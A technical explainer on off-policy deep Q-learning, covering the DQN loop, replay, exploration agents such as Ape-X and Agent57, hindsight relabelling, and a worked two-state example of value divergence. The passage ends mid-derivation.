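# Off-policy deep Q-learning: the benefits of exploratory data and the risk of divergence

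## Q-learning and learning from another policy's data

Q-learning is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, so the program can choose the action with the highest estimate. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 PhD thesis. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to compute the estimates. It became prominent when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same network design to play seven video games from the screen image and the score. The method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the best behaviour from data produced by other behaviour, such as the program's own earlier attempts, random exploration, or records of what people did. This is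 much of its appeal, but it also contributes to the method's best-known failure, in which the estimates climb far above any reward the program could obtain.

### States, actions and values

The program that acts is the agent. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a numerical reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The standard theory assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

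$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with three cells, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, stacked from top to bottom, with an exit above $s_1$ and another below $s_3$. The agent can move up or down, and either exit ends the episode. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in $s_1$ and always moves down gets its reward on the third move, so its return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

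The Q-function, or action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The Q-function of the best possible policy is $Q^*$. In the corridor it has six entries:

| State | $Q^*$ for up | $Q^*$ for down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0.81 |
| $s_2$ | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| $s_3$ | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Moving up from $s_3$ is a mistake, but the agent can still turn round, so the entry is 0.81 rather than 0. Moving up from $s_1$ ends the episode with no reward. An agent with this table needs no plan or model of the corridor, because it can look up the row for its current state and take the action with the larger value.

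The entries are tied to one another by the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the environment's randomness. For moving down from $s_2$, the equation gives $0 + 0.9 \times \max(0.81, 1) = 0.9$, which matches the table.

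Someone who knew the corridor's rules could solve the equation by starting with any table, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. About 22 rounds are enough to cut the error tenfold at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 230 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This shrinking makes the whole scheme safe for tables, but it can fail when the values are stored in something other than a table.

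### The update, and why it is off-policy

Q-learning does without the rules. It replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a single observed transition $(s, a, r, s')$ and moves the old estimate part of the way towards what that transition suggests:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \eta \,\big[\, y - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The target includes the current estimate for $s'$, so Q-learning updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping.

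Suppose the corridor agent has left by the bottom exit once and, with a step size of 1, has recorded $Q(s_3, \text{down}) = 1$, while every other entry is still 0. On its next attempt it moves down from $s_2$ to $s_3$ and receives a reward of 0. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times \max(0, 1) = 0.9$ and the TD error is 0.9. With $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate for moving down from $s_2$ rises from 0 to 0.45. A second identical visit raises it to 0.675, and further visits bring it towards 0.9. The entry for $s_1$ can start to rise only after the one for $s_2$ has, so the effect of the reward spreads backward one cell at a time.

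If the agent explores and moves up after arriving in $s_3$, the update does not change, because it uses the maximum over next actions regardless of which action the agent takes. The behaviour policy, which produced the data, moved up, whereas the target policy, whose value is being learned, always takes the highest-valued action and would move down. Learning is called "off-policy" when these two policies differ.

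SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is named after the data it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). Its target is $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent took next, rather than the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the agent's next action was up, whose estimate is still 0, so the target is 0 and the value of moving down from $s_2$ does not change. SARSA is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour that generates the data, including its exploration. If the corridor agent picks a random action one time in ten, and so moves up one time in twenty, SARSA's value for moving down from $s_2$ settles around 0.89, while Q-learning's settles at 0.9.

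The gap is tiny in the corridor because mistakes there lose little reward. They lose much more in the cliff-walking task of Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*. An agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and stepping off the cliff along one edge brings a penalty of 100 and sends it back to the start. Q-learning and SARSA both explored by taking a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, right along the edge, and its agent sometimes fell off while exploring. SARSA learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training. Q-learning still found the better policy for an agent that has stopped exploring, so evaluations of off-policy learners need to specify whether they measure reward during training or the learned policy's performance without exploration.

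Singh and colleagues point out that off-policy algorithms can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control, whereas a convergence proof for an on-policy algorithm must specify the exploration in more detail. SARSA converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its policy becomes greedy in the limit, for instance by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Q-learning does not require the agent's policy to become greedy.

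### What guarantees convergence for a table

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the data include infinitely many tries of every action in every state, and the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

The step-size condition is less obscure than it sounds. Steps of $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$ add up to only 1, so a bad starting value might never wash out. A constant step of 0.1 has the opposite problem: in a world with random outcomes, the estimate keeps jumping after each new one. Steps of $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$ satisfy both halves. (The corridor has no randomness, which is why a constant step works there.)

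Q-learning's convergence conditions don't specify which policy chose the actions or the order of the transitions. Watkins and Dayan note that the transitions need not form a continuous sequence, so one can end in a state and the next can begin in a different one. Their proof uses recorded experience by treating each transition as a card in a growing deck and defining an artificial process that runs by drawing old cards. After $n$ updates, the Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of that artificial process, and as the deck grows the process comes to match the real environment.

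The convergence proof also assumes that Q-values are stored in a lookup table. Watkins and Dayan state this assumption and add that Watkins's thesis had shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### From a table to a network: the DQN loop

Most problems of interest have too many states for a table. Mnih and colleagues gave their agent the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Even if every pixel were just black or white, there would be $2^{28{,}224}$ possible inputs, a number with about 8,500 digits. The agent would almost never see the same state twice, and a table doesn't generalize from one state to another.

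A neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ gets round this, because an update for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens. Mnih and colleagues called theirs a deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes the state as input and has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gives every number that the maximum needs. Training repeats five steps:

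1. Act. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent takes a random action, and otherwise the one with the highest output. In the 2013 experiments $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.
2. Store. The transition $(s, a, r, s')$ goes into a replay buffer, a memory of the most recent experience (a million frames in 2013), along with a flag if the episode ended.
3. Sample. The algorithm draws a batch of 32 transitions from the buffer, uniformly at random.
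4. Compute the target. For each transition, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, or just $y = r$ if the episode ended there.
5. Take a gradient step. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, treating $y$ as a fixed number even though it came from a network.

The $\theta^-$ in the fourth step denotes the weights of a target network, a copy that the algorithm updates only occasionally so that the target stays fixed between updates. The 2013 listing used the current weights. The 2015 version added the copy and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), extended the approach to 49 games.

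The replay buffer works only because Q-learning is off-policy. Most of its transitions were collected with older weights, and the current policy might not choose the action that followed each one. SARSA would use that old action in its update target, whereas Q-learning takes the maximum over its current action values. The 2013 DQN algorithm trains on one batch of 32 transitions after every new transition, so once the buffer is full, each transition is drawn about 32 times on average before it is replaced.

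Mnih and colleagues' second reason for using the buffer was that consecutive frames look nearly alike and the data depend on the current policy. If the best action is moving left, the training data fill up with the left side of the screen, and when the preferred action changes, the data change too. Random draws from a long memory average over many past policies. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reported that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

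Reuse has a limit, though, which Watkins and Dayan had noted two decades earlier. Replaying old transitions biases the values towards the sample the agent happened to collect. If the agent replays them endlessly, it learns the actions that are best for that sample rather than for the environment itself.

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to $-1$, 0 or 1 so that the same learning rate would suit every game. Clipping also makes some wrong value estimates easy to detect, because no true value can then exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An output of 5,000 is therefore wrong in any game.

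### Continuous actions: a second network in place of the maximum

With 18 joystick actions, Q-learning finds the maximum Q-value by comparing 18 network outputs. A robot arm with seven motors, each taking any torque in a range, has infinitely many actions, so the algorithm can't compare them all. Even dividing each motor's range into ten levels gives ten million combinations, and the algorithm needs a maximum for every transition in every batch. Some methods search for a good action at each step. QT-Opt, which Murphy describes, does this by random sampling.

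The more common answer is to train a second network to output the maximising action directly. This network is the actor, $\mu_\phi(s)$, and the Q-network becomes the critic. The critic's target is now

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu_{\phi^-}(s');\theta^-)$$

with the actor's choice standing where the maximum used to be. The actor learns in turn from the critic: for each sampled state, the algorithm nudges $\phi$ in whichever direction raises $Q(s, \mu_\phi(s);\theta)$. The rest of the DQN loop carries over, replay buffer included, and the next action in the target still comes from the current policy and not from the data. Murphy accordingly introduces DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the early deep version, as Q-learning for continuous actions that learns a policy to predict the maximiser. It explores by adding noise to the actor's output.

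Two successors keep this structure. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target, updates the actor less often, and adds a little noise to the target action. SAC (soft actor-critic) has an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and it adds a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. Its target therefore uses an action drawn from the current policy instead of a single best one. Like the maximum they replace, the actors in DDPG, TD3 and SAC tend to favour actions the critic overestimates, because they are trained to choose actions with high estimates whether or not those estimates are accurate.

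### The deadly triad

Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when a network replaces the table. The deadly triad is the combination of function approximation (a network or other formula in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Value learning that has all three can diverge, because changing an estimate can also shift its target. Removing any one of the three helps. Tabular Q-learning has no approximation and converges. Learning from complete observed returns does not bootstrap, so its targets do not shift with the estimates. On-policy learning of a fixed policy's values with a linear approximator also converges, as Murphy notes, and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached superhuman play in the 1990s, learned on-policy with a small neural network. DQN and the actor-critic methods have the whole triad. Researchers knew of the danger well before 2013, and Mnih and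 colleagues write that it had pushed most work towards linear approximators, which had better guarantees. Their own network had no convergence guarantee, but it beat every earlier method on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

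## What off-policy data buys: exploration, reuse and other agents' experience

Learning on-policy avoids the deadly triad, either with SARSA or with a method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a policy directly using its own latest attempts. The first decision in a project is therefore whether off-policy data is worth the risk. Off-policy data lets an agent explore without distorting what it learns, and lets one learner use experience from many agents, including people. The learner can also use each transition repeatedly and for more than one purpose. How much these benefits matter depends mostly on how much time or money each step in the environment takes.

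### Learning the best policy while exploring

The cliff-walking task quantifies the first advantage. The grid has four rows and twelve columns, with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and the cliff between them. The shortest route takes 13 steps, so an agent that follows it exactly gets a return of −13. SARSA's safer route along the top row takes 17 steps. While both agents still took a random action one time in ten, Sutton and Barto's Q-learning agent got roughly −50 per episode and the SARSA agent roughly −25.

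Arithmetic gives about the same figure for Q-learning. A quarter of the random actions move the agent toward the cliff, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the 11 exposed steps on the short route. The chance of at least one fall in a crossing is $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or about 24%. A fallen agent has to start again, so it falls about once for every three completed episodes and loses about 32 points per episode. The 13 steps of the route and a few wasted ones account for the rest of the loss.

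Once exploration stops, Q-learning scores 4 points more per episode than SARSA. But it scored about 12,500 points less over the 500 training episodes, so it would need some 3,100 episodes without exploration to catch up. That loss does not matter in a simulator, but it may decide which algorithm to use on a machine that breaks when it falls.

Q-learning ignores only the randomness that the agent adds to its own actions. If the floor were slippery and one step in ten went astray whatever the agent chose, the recorded transitions would include the slips, and Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge.

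The behaviour policy can be arbitrarily bad as long as it still reaches everything that matters. In a small task from the teaching tool *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), Q-learning found the best policy within 600 episodes whether 5%, 30% or all of its actions were random, though learning was slower and noisier with fully random actions. But the task is so small that random actions soon reach the goal. Some Atari games require hundreds of actions before the first reward, and random behaviour almost never finds a reward to learn from in those games.

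### Many explorers, one learner

No single exploration rate suits a long game. An agent that takes a random action 40% of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of going twenty steps without one, so it rarely gets far. An agent that almost never acts randomly gets far but sees little outside its current policy. Off-policy learning removes the need to choose one rate, because agents with different rates can add to the same replay buffer.

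Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, built this arrangement at scale under the name Ape-X. Their Atari system ran 360 copies of the game, each with its own actor, a process that plays using a recent copy of the network. Actor $i$ of $N$ took a random action with probability

$$\varepsilon_i = 0.4^{\,1 + 7i/(N-1)}$$

which runs from 0.4 for the first actor to about 0.0007 for the last. The actor in the middle acts randomly about one step in 60, and has a 72% chance of getting through twenty steps without a random action. All the actors wrote to a shared buffer of about two million transitions. One learner drew from it, favouring transitions with large TD errors, and the actors fetched its new weights every 400 frames.

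Atari results are usually reported as human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. Ape-X reached a median of 434% over 57 games after five days of training, against 223% after ten days for Rainbow, a DQN with several improvements combined. But Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game, about 12 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second, while Rainbow used 200 million.

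Having 360 separate exploration rates probably contributed little to this gain, since a fixed set of six did nearly as well. Adding actors, from 8 up to 256, consistently improved performance, even though the learner made the same number of updates. To test whether this was only because the data was fresher, Horgan and colleagues ran 32 actors and stored every transition eight times, which renewed the buffer as fast as 256 actors would. Performance fell short of the real 256, and the duplicates sometimes did harm. Fresher data alone didn't explain the gain, which they attributed to the amount of distinct experience.

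Different exploration rates still amount to different amounts of random fumbling. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, trained policies that look for new situations on purpose. Their agent, usually called NGU, receives an extra reward for novelty, called an intrinsic reward:

$$r^{i} = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

The first factor is high when the current screen differs from earlier screens in the same episode, and it fades as the episode goes on. The second, $\alpha$, measures novelty over all of training. It comes from Random Network Distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

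Policy $j$ in the family then maximises $r^{e} + \beta_j r^{i}$, where $r^{e}$ is the game's own reward. The policy with $\beta_j = 0$ maximises only the score, while one with a large $\beta_j$ mainly seeks novelty. One network stores the values of all 32 policies, with $j$ as an extra input, and learns from the shared buffer. Because the policies share weights, the score-seeking policy improves from what the novelty-seeking ones find. NGU had a median of 1,344% and was the first agent to score in *Pitfall!* (8,400 on average) without demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

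*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) addressed two weaknesses in NGU. One was that a single network had to represent the values of two very different kinds of reward, score and novelty. The paper demonstrates the problem in a 15-by-15 room, empty except for one coin that ends the episode when collected. The score-seeking policy should fetch the coin at once, while the novelty-seeking policy should avoid it to keep exploring. As the weight on novelty grew, NGU's score-seeking policy increasingly failed to fetch the coin. Agent57 largely fixed this by using a separate network for each kind of reward and adding their outputs.

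The other weakness was that NGU picked among its 32 policies uniformly, regardless of how much each contributed. Agent57 gives each actor a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the best game scores over the actor's last 160 episodes, after adding a bonus for policies it has seldom tried. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the choice of policy determines both how far ahead the actor looks and how much it explores.

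| Agent | Games above the human score (of 57) | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent57 | 57 | 1,933% |
| R2D2 with the selector | 54 | 2,358% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 1,936% |
| NGU | 51 | 1,360% |
| MuZero | 51 | 2,382% |

NGU was built on R2D2, a distributed descendant of DQN, and MuZero plans with a learned model. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human score in every game, but R2D2 with the selector beat the human score in 54 games without a novelty reward and had a higher median than Agent57. So part of Agent57's success came from choosing the discount well, and novelty-seeking mattered for the last few games. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, about 41 years of play, for *Skiing*. The main difficulty there was delay, because the reward comes only at the end.

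### Hard exploration since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce the amount of experience that exploration requires. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent with an intrinsic reward based on learning progress began to score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. A re-implementation of NGU scored nothing in 50 million steps. This is little evidence of how NGU would do over the billions of frames it was designed for, but it shows that the method performs badly with much less training.

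In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado reported in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* the best results so far among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Their agent, Wayfarer, still uses Q-learning with a replay buffer. They tested it on the ten games that Badia and colleagues had singled out as hardest, using the same hyperparameters for all ten. Its largest gains were in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

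The strongest challenge to the off-policy approach comes from a method that explores without reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game, taking random actions for a few steps at a time. When the agent dies in one copy, that copy restarts from a saved state of the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties going to the one with the most novel screen. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each route and gradually moving the starting point back. The search needed about a tenth of the interactions that standard novelty-reward methods use, and the resulting policies set records in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* among methods without game-specific knowledge.

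The search discards its actions and keeps only the sequence of states, so it leaves no exploratory data for a Q-function to learn from. It needs an environment that can return to any saved state. Wayfarer doesn't need this, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Data from people

Nothing in the Q-learning target requires the data to come from the learner's relatives. A person's game will do, and the algorithm doesn't need to know how likely the person was to choose each action. (Methods that reweight the data to match the target policy usually do need those probabilities, and people can't supply them.)

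*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to Ape-X by having the learner sample from two buffers. The algorithm fills one with demonstrations before training starts, and the actors keep filling the other during training. The demonstrations include rewards that random exploration would take a very long time to find, so the actors can explore with much less randomness than in the original Ape-X.

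The actors' own buffer also matters because experts seldom make gross mistakes. Their play therefore contains little evidence of how bad those mistakes are, and a network may assign them high values. An agent that can act will try such an action and see the poor result, but a network trained only on a fixed set of recordings can't test its estimates this way.

### Using each transition many times

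Replay lets Q-learning keep using old transitions. PPO needs data from its current policy, so it can reuse each batch only a few times before discarding it.

Suppose a network needs a million updates, each on 32 transitions. If it takes one environment step per update and fills the batches with replayed transitions, as the 2013 DQN did, it needs a million steps. If it can use each transition only once, it needs 32 million. The real saving is smaller than 32-fold, because the network learns less from a transition the thirtieth time than the first.

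Off-policy learning is useful for physical robots because they collect data slowly. Seohong Park's post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) cites a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes of real time with an off-policy method. Park estimates that a robot would need more than several months, with a person standing by to reset it, to collect as many samples as language-model developers use in reinforcement learning. The tasks are very different, so the comparison better illustrates how long fresh data takes to collect than how efficient on-policy or off-policy methods are.

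The Atari comparison in Horgan and colleagues' paper is at least on one benchmark, though it is history by now and mixes data, time and hardware. The scores here are medians when the agent starts from positions in human games, a harder test than the one above:

| Method | How it learns | Frames per game | Training time | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | off-policy, replay | 200 million | 9.5 days | 68% |
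| A3C | on-policy | not listed | 4 days | 117% |
| Rainbow | off-policy, replay | 200 million | 10 days | 153% |
| UNREAL | on-policy, plus replay for side tasks | 250 million | not listed | 250% |
| Ape-X | off-policy, replay, 360 actors | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 358% |

A3C, an on-policy method that ran on 16 processor cores, beat the plain DQN in less than half the training time but lost to Rainbow. UNREAL beat Rainbow on a similar number of frames, although its developers tuned it separately for each game. The table suggests that replay helps, that a hybrid can get much of the benefit, and that the rest of the design matters as much as whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. It doesn't show that off-policy methods need a fixed fraction of the data that on-policy methods need.

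Ape-X also shows that the value of reuse depends on how easy data is to collect. Its actors produced about 12,500 transitions a second while the learner trained on about 9,700, so the average transition was used less than once, compared with 32 times in the 2013 DQN. It got just over twice Rainbow's score for 114 times the frames, which is worthwhile only if frames are very easy to collect. Horgan and colleagues say that the approach doesn't directly apply where data is hard to obtain. The alternative, doing more training on less data, has its own stability problems.

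### One stream, many policies and goals

A robot driving around a room collects data about much more than its assigned task, such as how soon it would hit a wall if it drove straight on, or how to get back to its charger. To learn these on-policy, the robot would have to drive around separately for each one.

Horde, an architecture that Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2011, runs many small learners, called demons, on a robot's single stream of experience. Each demon has its own target policy, its own signal to add up in place of the reward, and its own rule for when to stop. At every step the robot takes one action, and every demon whose policy might have taken it can learn from the result, whichever policy chose the action. Adding a demon takes more computation but no extra robot time.

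Horde trains its demons on a fixed list of questions. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead chooses new goals after the agent has acted, from those it happened to reach. It uses a Q-function with the goal as an extra input, $Q(s,a,g)$, and suits tasks where the agent gets a reward only on reaching the goal.

Suppose an agent on a large grid starts at (1,1) and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at (5,1) and 0 otherwise. It moves right, up and up, then stops at (2,3), so all three rewards are 0. If its value estimates also start at 0, Q-learning learns nothing from the attempt.

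Now relabel the same moves as an attempt to reach (2,3). The last move earns 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 1, and updates that run from the last move to the first, the targets are:

| Move | Reward for goal (5,1) | Reward for goal (2,3) | Target for goal (2,3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, from (1,1) to (2,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Up, from (2,1) to (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
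| Up, from (2,2) to (2,3) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The failed attempt is now a successful demonstration of how to reach (2,3). The algorithm can also treat (2,2) as the goal of the first two moves and (2,1) as the goal of the first, which gives six relabelled transitions from three real ones. A network that has learned to reach (2,3) can partly generalise to (3,3), and with more attempts the reachable region spreads towards (5,1).

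This is legitimate because the grid responds to a move in the same way whatever the agent's goal, and the learner can compute the reward for any goal. The learner also has to be off-policy, because the agent chose these moves while heading for (5,1), and a policy for (2,3) might have chosen others.

Relabelling goals can bias the estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose a move lands in cell A one time in ten and in cell B otherwise. If the algorithm trains only on goals relabelled as the cell the agent reached, the data for goal A contains only the moves that landed in A, so the estimated chance of reaching A is 1 instead of 0.1. Including the original goals in training, with their failures, reduces the error but may not remove it.

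Wayfarer applies the same principle to skills instead of goals. One of its networks learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves and that depend on its actions. Another network learns two skills for each feature except the first, one rewarded for raising the feature and one for lowering it, so $d$ features give $2(d-1)$ skills. All the skills train on every batch from a single replay buffer, with rewards computed from the current features when the batch is used. The same transition can therefore earn different rewards each time it is sampled, as the features improve.

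A third network decides when to use the skills by learning the value of each skill and each ordinary joystick action from the game's reward. After the first step of a skill, the buffer records the individual joystick actions, so the network also learns to play without the skill. Lintunen and Machado observed that the agent seemed to favour skills at the edge of what it had explored and ordinary actions in familiar places. We can't tell how much of the score came from sharing the data from their comparison with earlier agents. But learning the skills on-policy would have required separate play for each one, and the rewards would have been out of date by the time that play was finished.

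### When the benefits shrink

Fast simulation removes most of the reason to reuse data. If generating a million new steps takes a few seconds, an on-policy method can discard old data and keep its simpler, more stable learning problem. Park notes that this is the situation in board games and in training language models, and that most of the large practical successes of reinforcement learning came from there. OpenAI Five, which beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, used PPO, and variants of on-policy policy-gradient methods dominate language-model training. Park asks readers for an off-policy success on the same scale and offers none. These successes aren't a controlled comparison, since teams with plentiful data have little reason to try anything else, but Park works on off-policy methods and would presumably like to have found an example. Off-policy methods have recently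 become fast in massively parallel simulation too, so training time alone no longer rules them out when data is plentiful.

The case for off-policy exploration is also weaker when a simulator can save and restore its state, since Mhammedi and Cohan's search explored without a Q-function. Restoring a saved state is often impractical on physical systems.

The benefits of off-policy data also depend on the task. If ordinary random actions find the reward quickly, a family of exploratory policies is unnecessary, and if the agent has a single fixed task, there may be nothing useful to relabel. An agent that must keep exploring after deployment, or whose mistakes during training are costly, may do better learning a route like SARSA's 17-step one. The choice of behaviour policy is also less free in practice than in theory. Horgan and colleagues warn that this policy affects the quality of the network's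 approximation as well as what the agent discovers, and one of their runs, with the replay buffer cut to 250,000 transitions, diverged.

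## How value estimates diverge: a two-state example

It is hard to see why one run diverges and another does not in a network with millions of weights, but in 1996 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example with only two states and one weight. In the version used here, state $s_1$ always leads to $s_2$, and $s_2$ always leads back to itself, whereas the original could also end at $s_2$. There is only one action and every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The estimates are $w$ for $s_1$ and $2w$ for $s_2$, where $w$ is the single weight. Setting $w = 0$ makes both estimates correct, yet bootstrapped updates can push $w$ away from 0 without limit.

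### Following the weight

Suppose the learner trains only on the transition from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Like DQN, it treats the target as a fixed number and moves the estimate towards it. The target is $0 + \gamma \times 2w$ and the estimate is $w$, so the TD error is $(2\gamma - 1)w$. With a step size of $\alpha$, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, the target is 19.8 and the TD error is 9.8, so $w$ rises to 10.98. This brings the estimate for $s_1$ closer to the old target, but it also raises the estimate for $s_2$ from 20 to 21.96. The next target is therefore 21.74, and the TD error grows to 10.76. Every update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so after 100 updates $w$ is about 11,500 times its starting value. If $w$ starts at 1, the estimate for $s_2$ passes 100 after 42 updates, which is the largest return possible at this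 discount when rewards are clipped at 1. In a training log, this would appear as a TD error that keeps growing in proportion to the estimates.

A smaller step size only delays the growth. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the same 11,500-fold increase takes about 9,500 updates. If $w$ starts below 0, it diverges to minus infinity instead, so the divergence does not depend on optimism. It requires only a discount factor above 0.5.

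Training on $s_2$ pulls $w$ back towards 0, but weakly. The target there is $2\gamma w$ and the estimate is $2w$, so the TD error is $-2(1-\gamma)w$. The estimate moves twice as fast as the weight, which doubles the gradient step:

$$\Delta w = -4\alpha(1 - \gamma)\,w$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this lowers $w$ by 0.4%, while the update from $s_1$ raises it by 9.8%. The correction is small because $s_2$ bootstraps from itself, so its target is 99% of its current estimate, however wrong that estimate is.

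If every batch contains both transitions in equal numbers, the average change is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(6\gamma - 5)w$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$. More generally, $w$ shrinks only if the number of $s_2$ transitions for each $s_1$ transition is above $(2\gamma-1)/\big(4(1-\gamma)\big)$:

| $\gamma$ | Rise in $w$ from $s_1$ ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Fall in $w$ from $s_2$ ($\alpha = 0.1$) | $s_2$ transitions needed per $s_1$ transition |
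| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 5/6 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.8% | 0.4% | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 9.98% | 0.04% | 249.5 |

On-policy data naturally contain the two states in the right proportion. An agent that starts in $s_1$ visits it once and spends every later step in $s_2$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it reaches that proportion after 26 steps. The proportion matters more here than which policy chose the actions. If the experimenter cut every episode at ten steps and still bootstrapped from the last state, the data would contain nine steps in $s_2$ for each step in $s_1$, and $w$ would diverge even though every action came from the target policy.

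Off-policy data can break the proportion much more easily. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the same two states a second action, so that from either state the agent can go left to $s_1$ or right to $s_2$. The target policy always goes right. The behaviour policy goes each way half the time and so spends half its time in each state. The learner multiplies each update by the target policy's probability of taking the action divided by the behaviour policy's, a correction called importance sampling. It therefore ignores leftward moves and counts rightward moves double. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, a move right from $s_1$ raises $w$ by 1.6 and a move right from $s_2$ lowers it by 0.8. The two moves are equally common, so $w$ grows. Under the target policy the agent would have stayed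 in $s_2$, where the updates lower $w$, but the behaviour policy keeps returning it to $s_1$.

### Why on-policy data keep linear learning stable

The same analysis works for any linear approximator, which describes each state by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, its features, and estimates the value as the weighted sum $\phi(s)^\top w$. In the example the features are just 1 and 2. On average, an update changes the weights by

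$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(b - A w), \qquad A = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

The matrix $\Phi$ has one row of features per state, $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the target policy, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries $d(s)$ are the share of updates that each state receives. The vector $b$ depends on the rewards and has no effect on stability. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $y^\top A y > 0$ for every non-zero $y$, then small enough steps bring $w$ to a single fixed point.

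In the two-state example, $A$ is a single number, $d(s_1)(1-2\gamma) + 4d(s_2)(1-\gamma)$, and $w$ diverges when $A$ is negative. In Sutton and colleagues' version, $A$ is $-0.2$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses the original chain at $\gamma = 0.99$ with a dataset in which 99% of the transitions start in $s_1$, which makes $A$ about $-0.97$.

Sutton and colleagues use a simple test for whether $A$ is positive definite. It is enough that every column of $D(I - \gamma P)$ has a positive sum. The sum for state $s$ is

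$$d(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} d(s')\,P(s', s)$$

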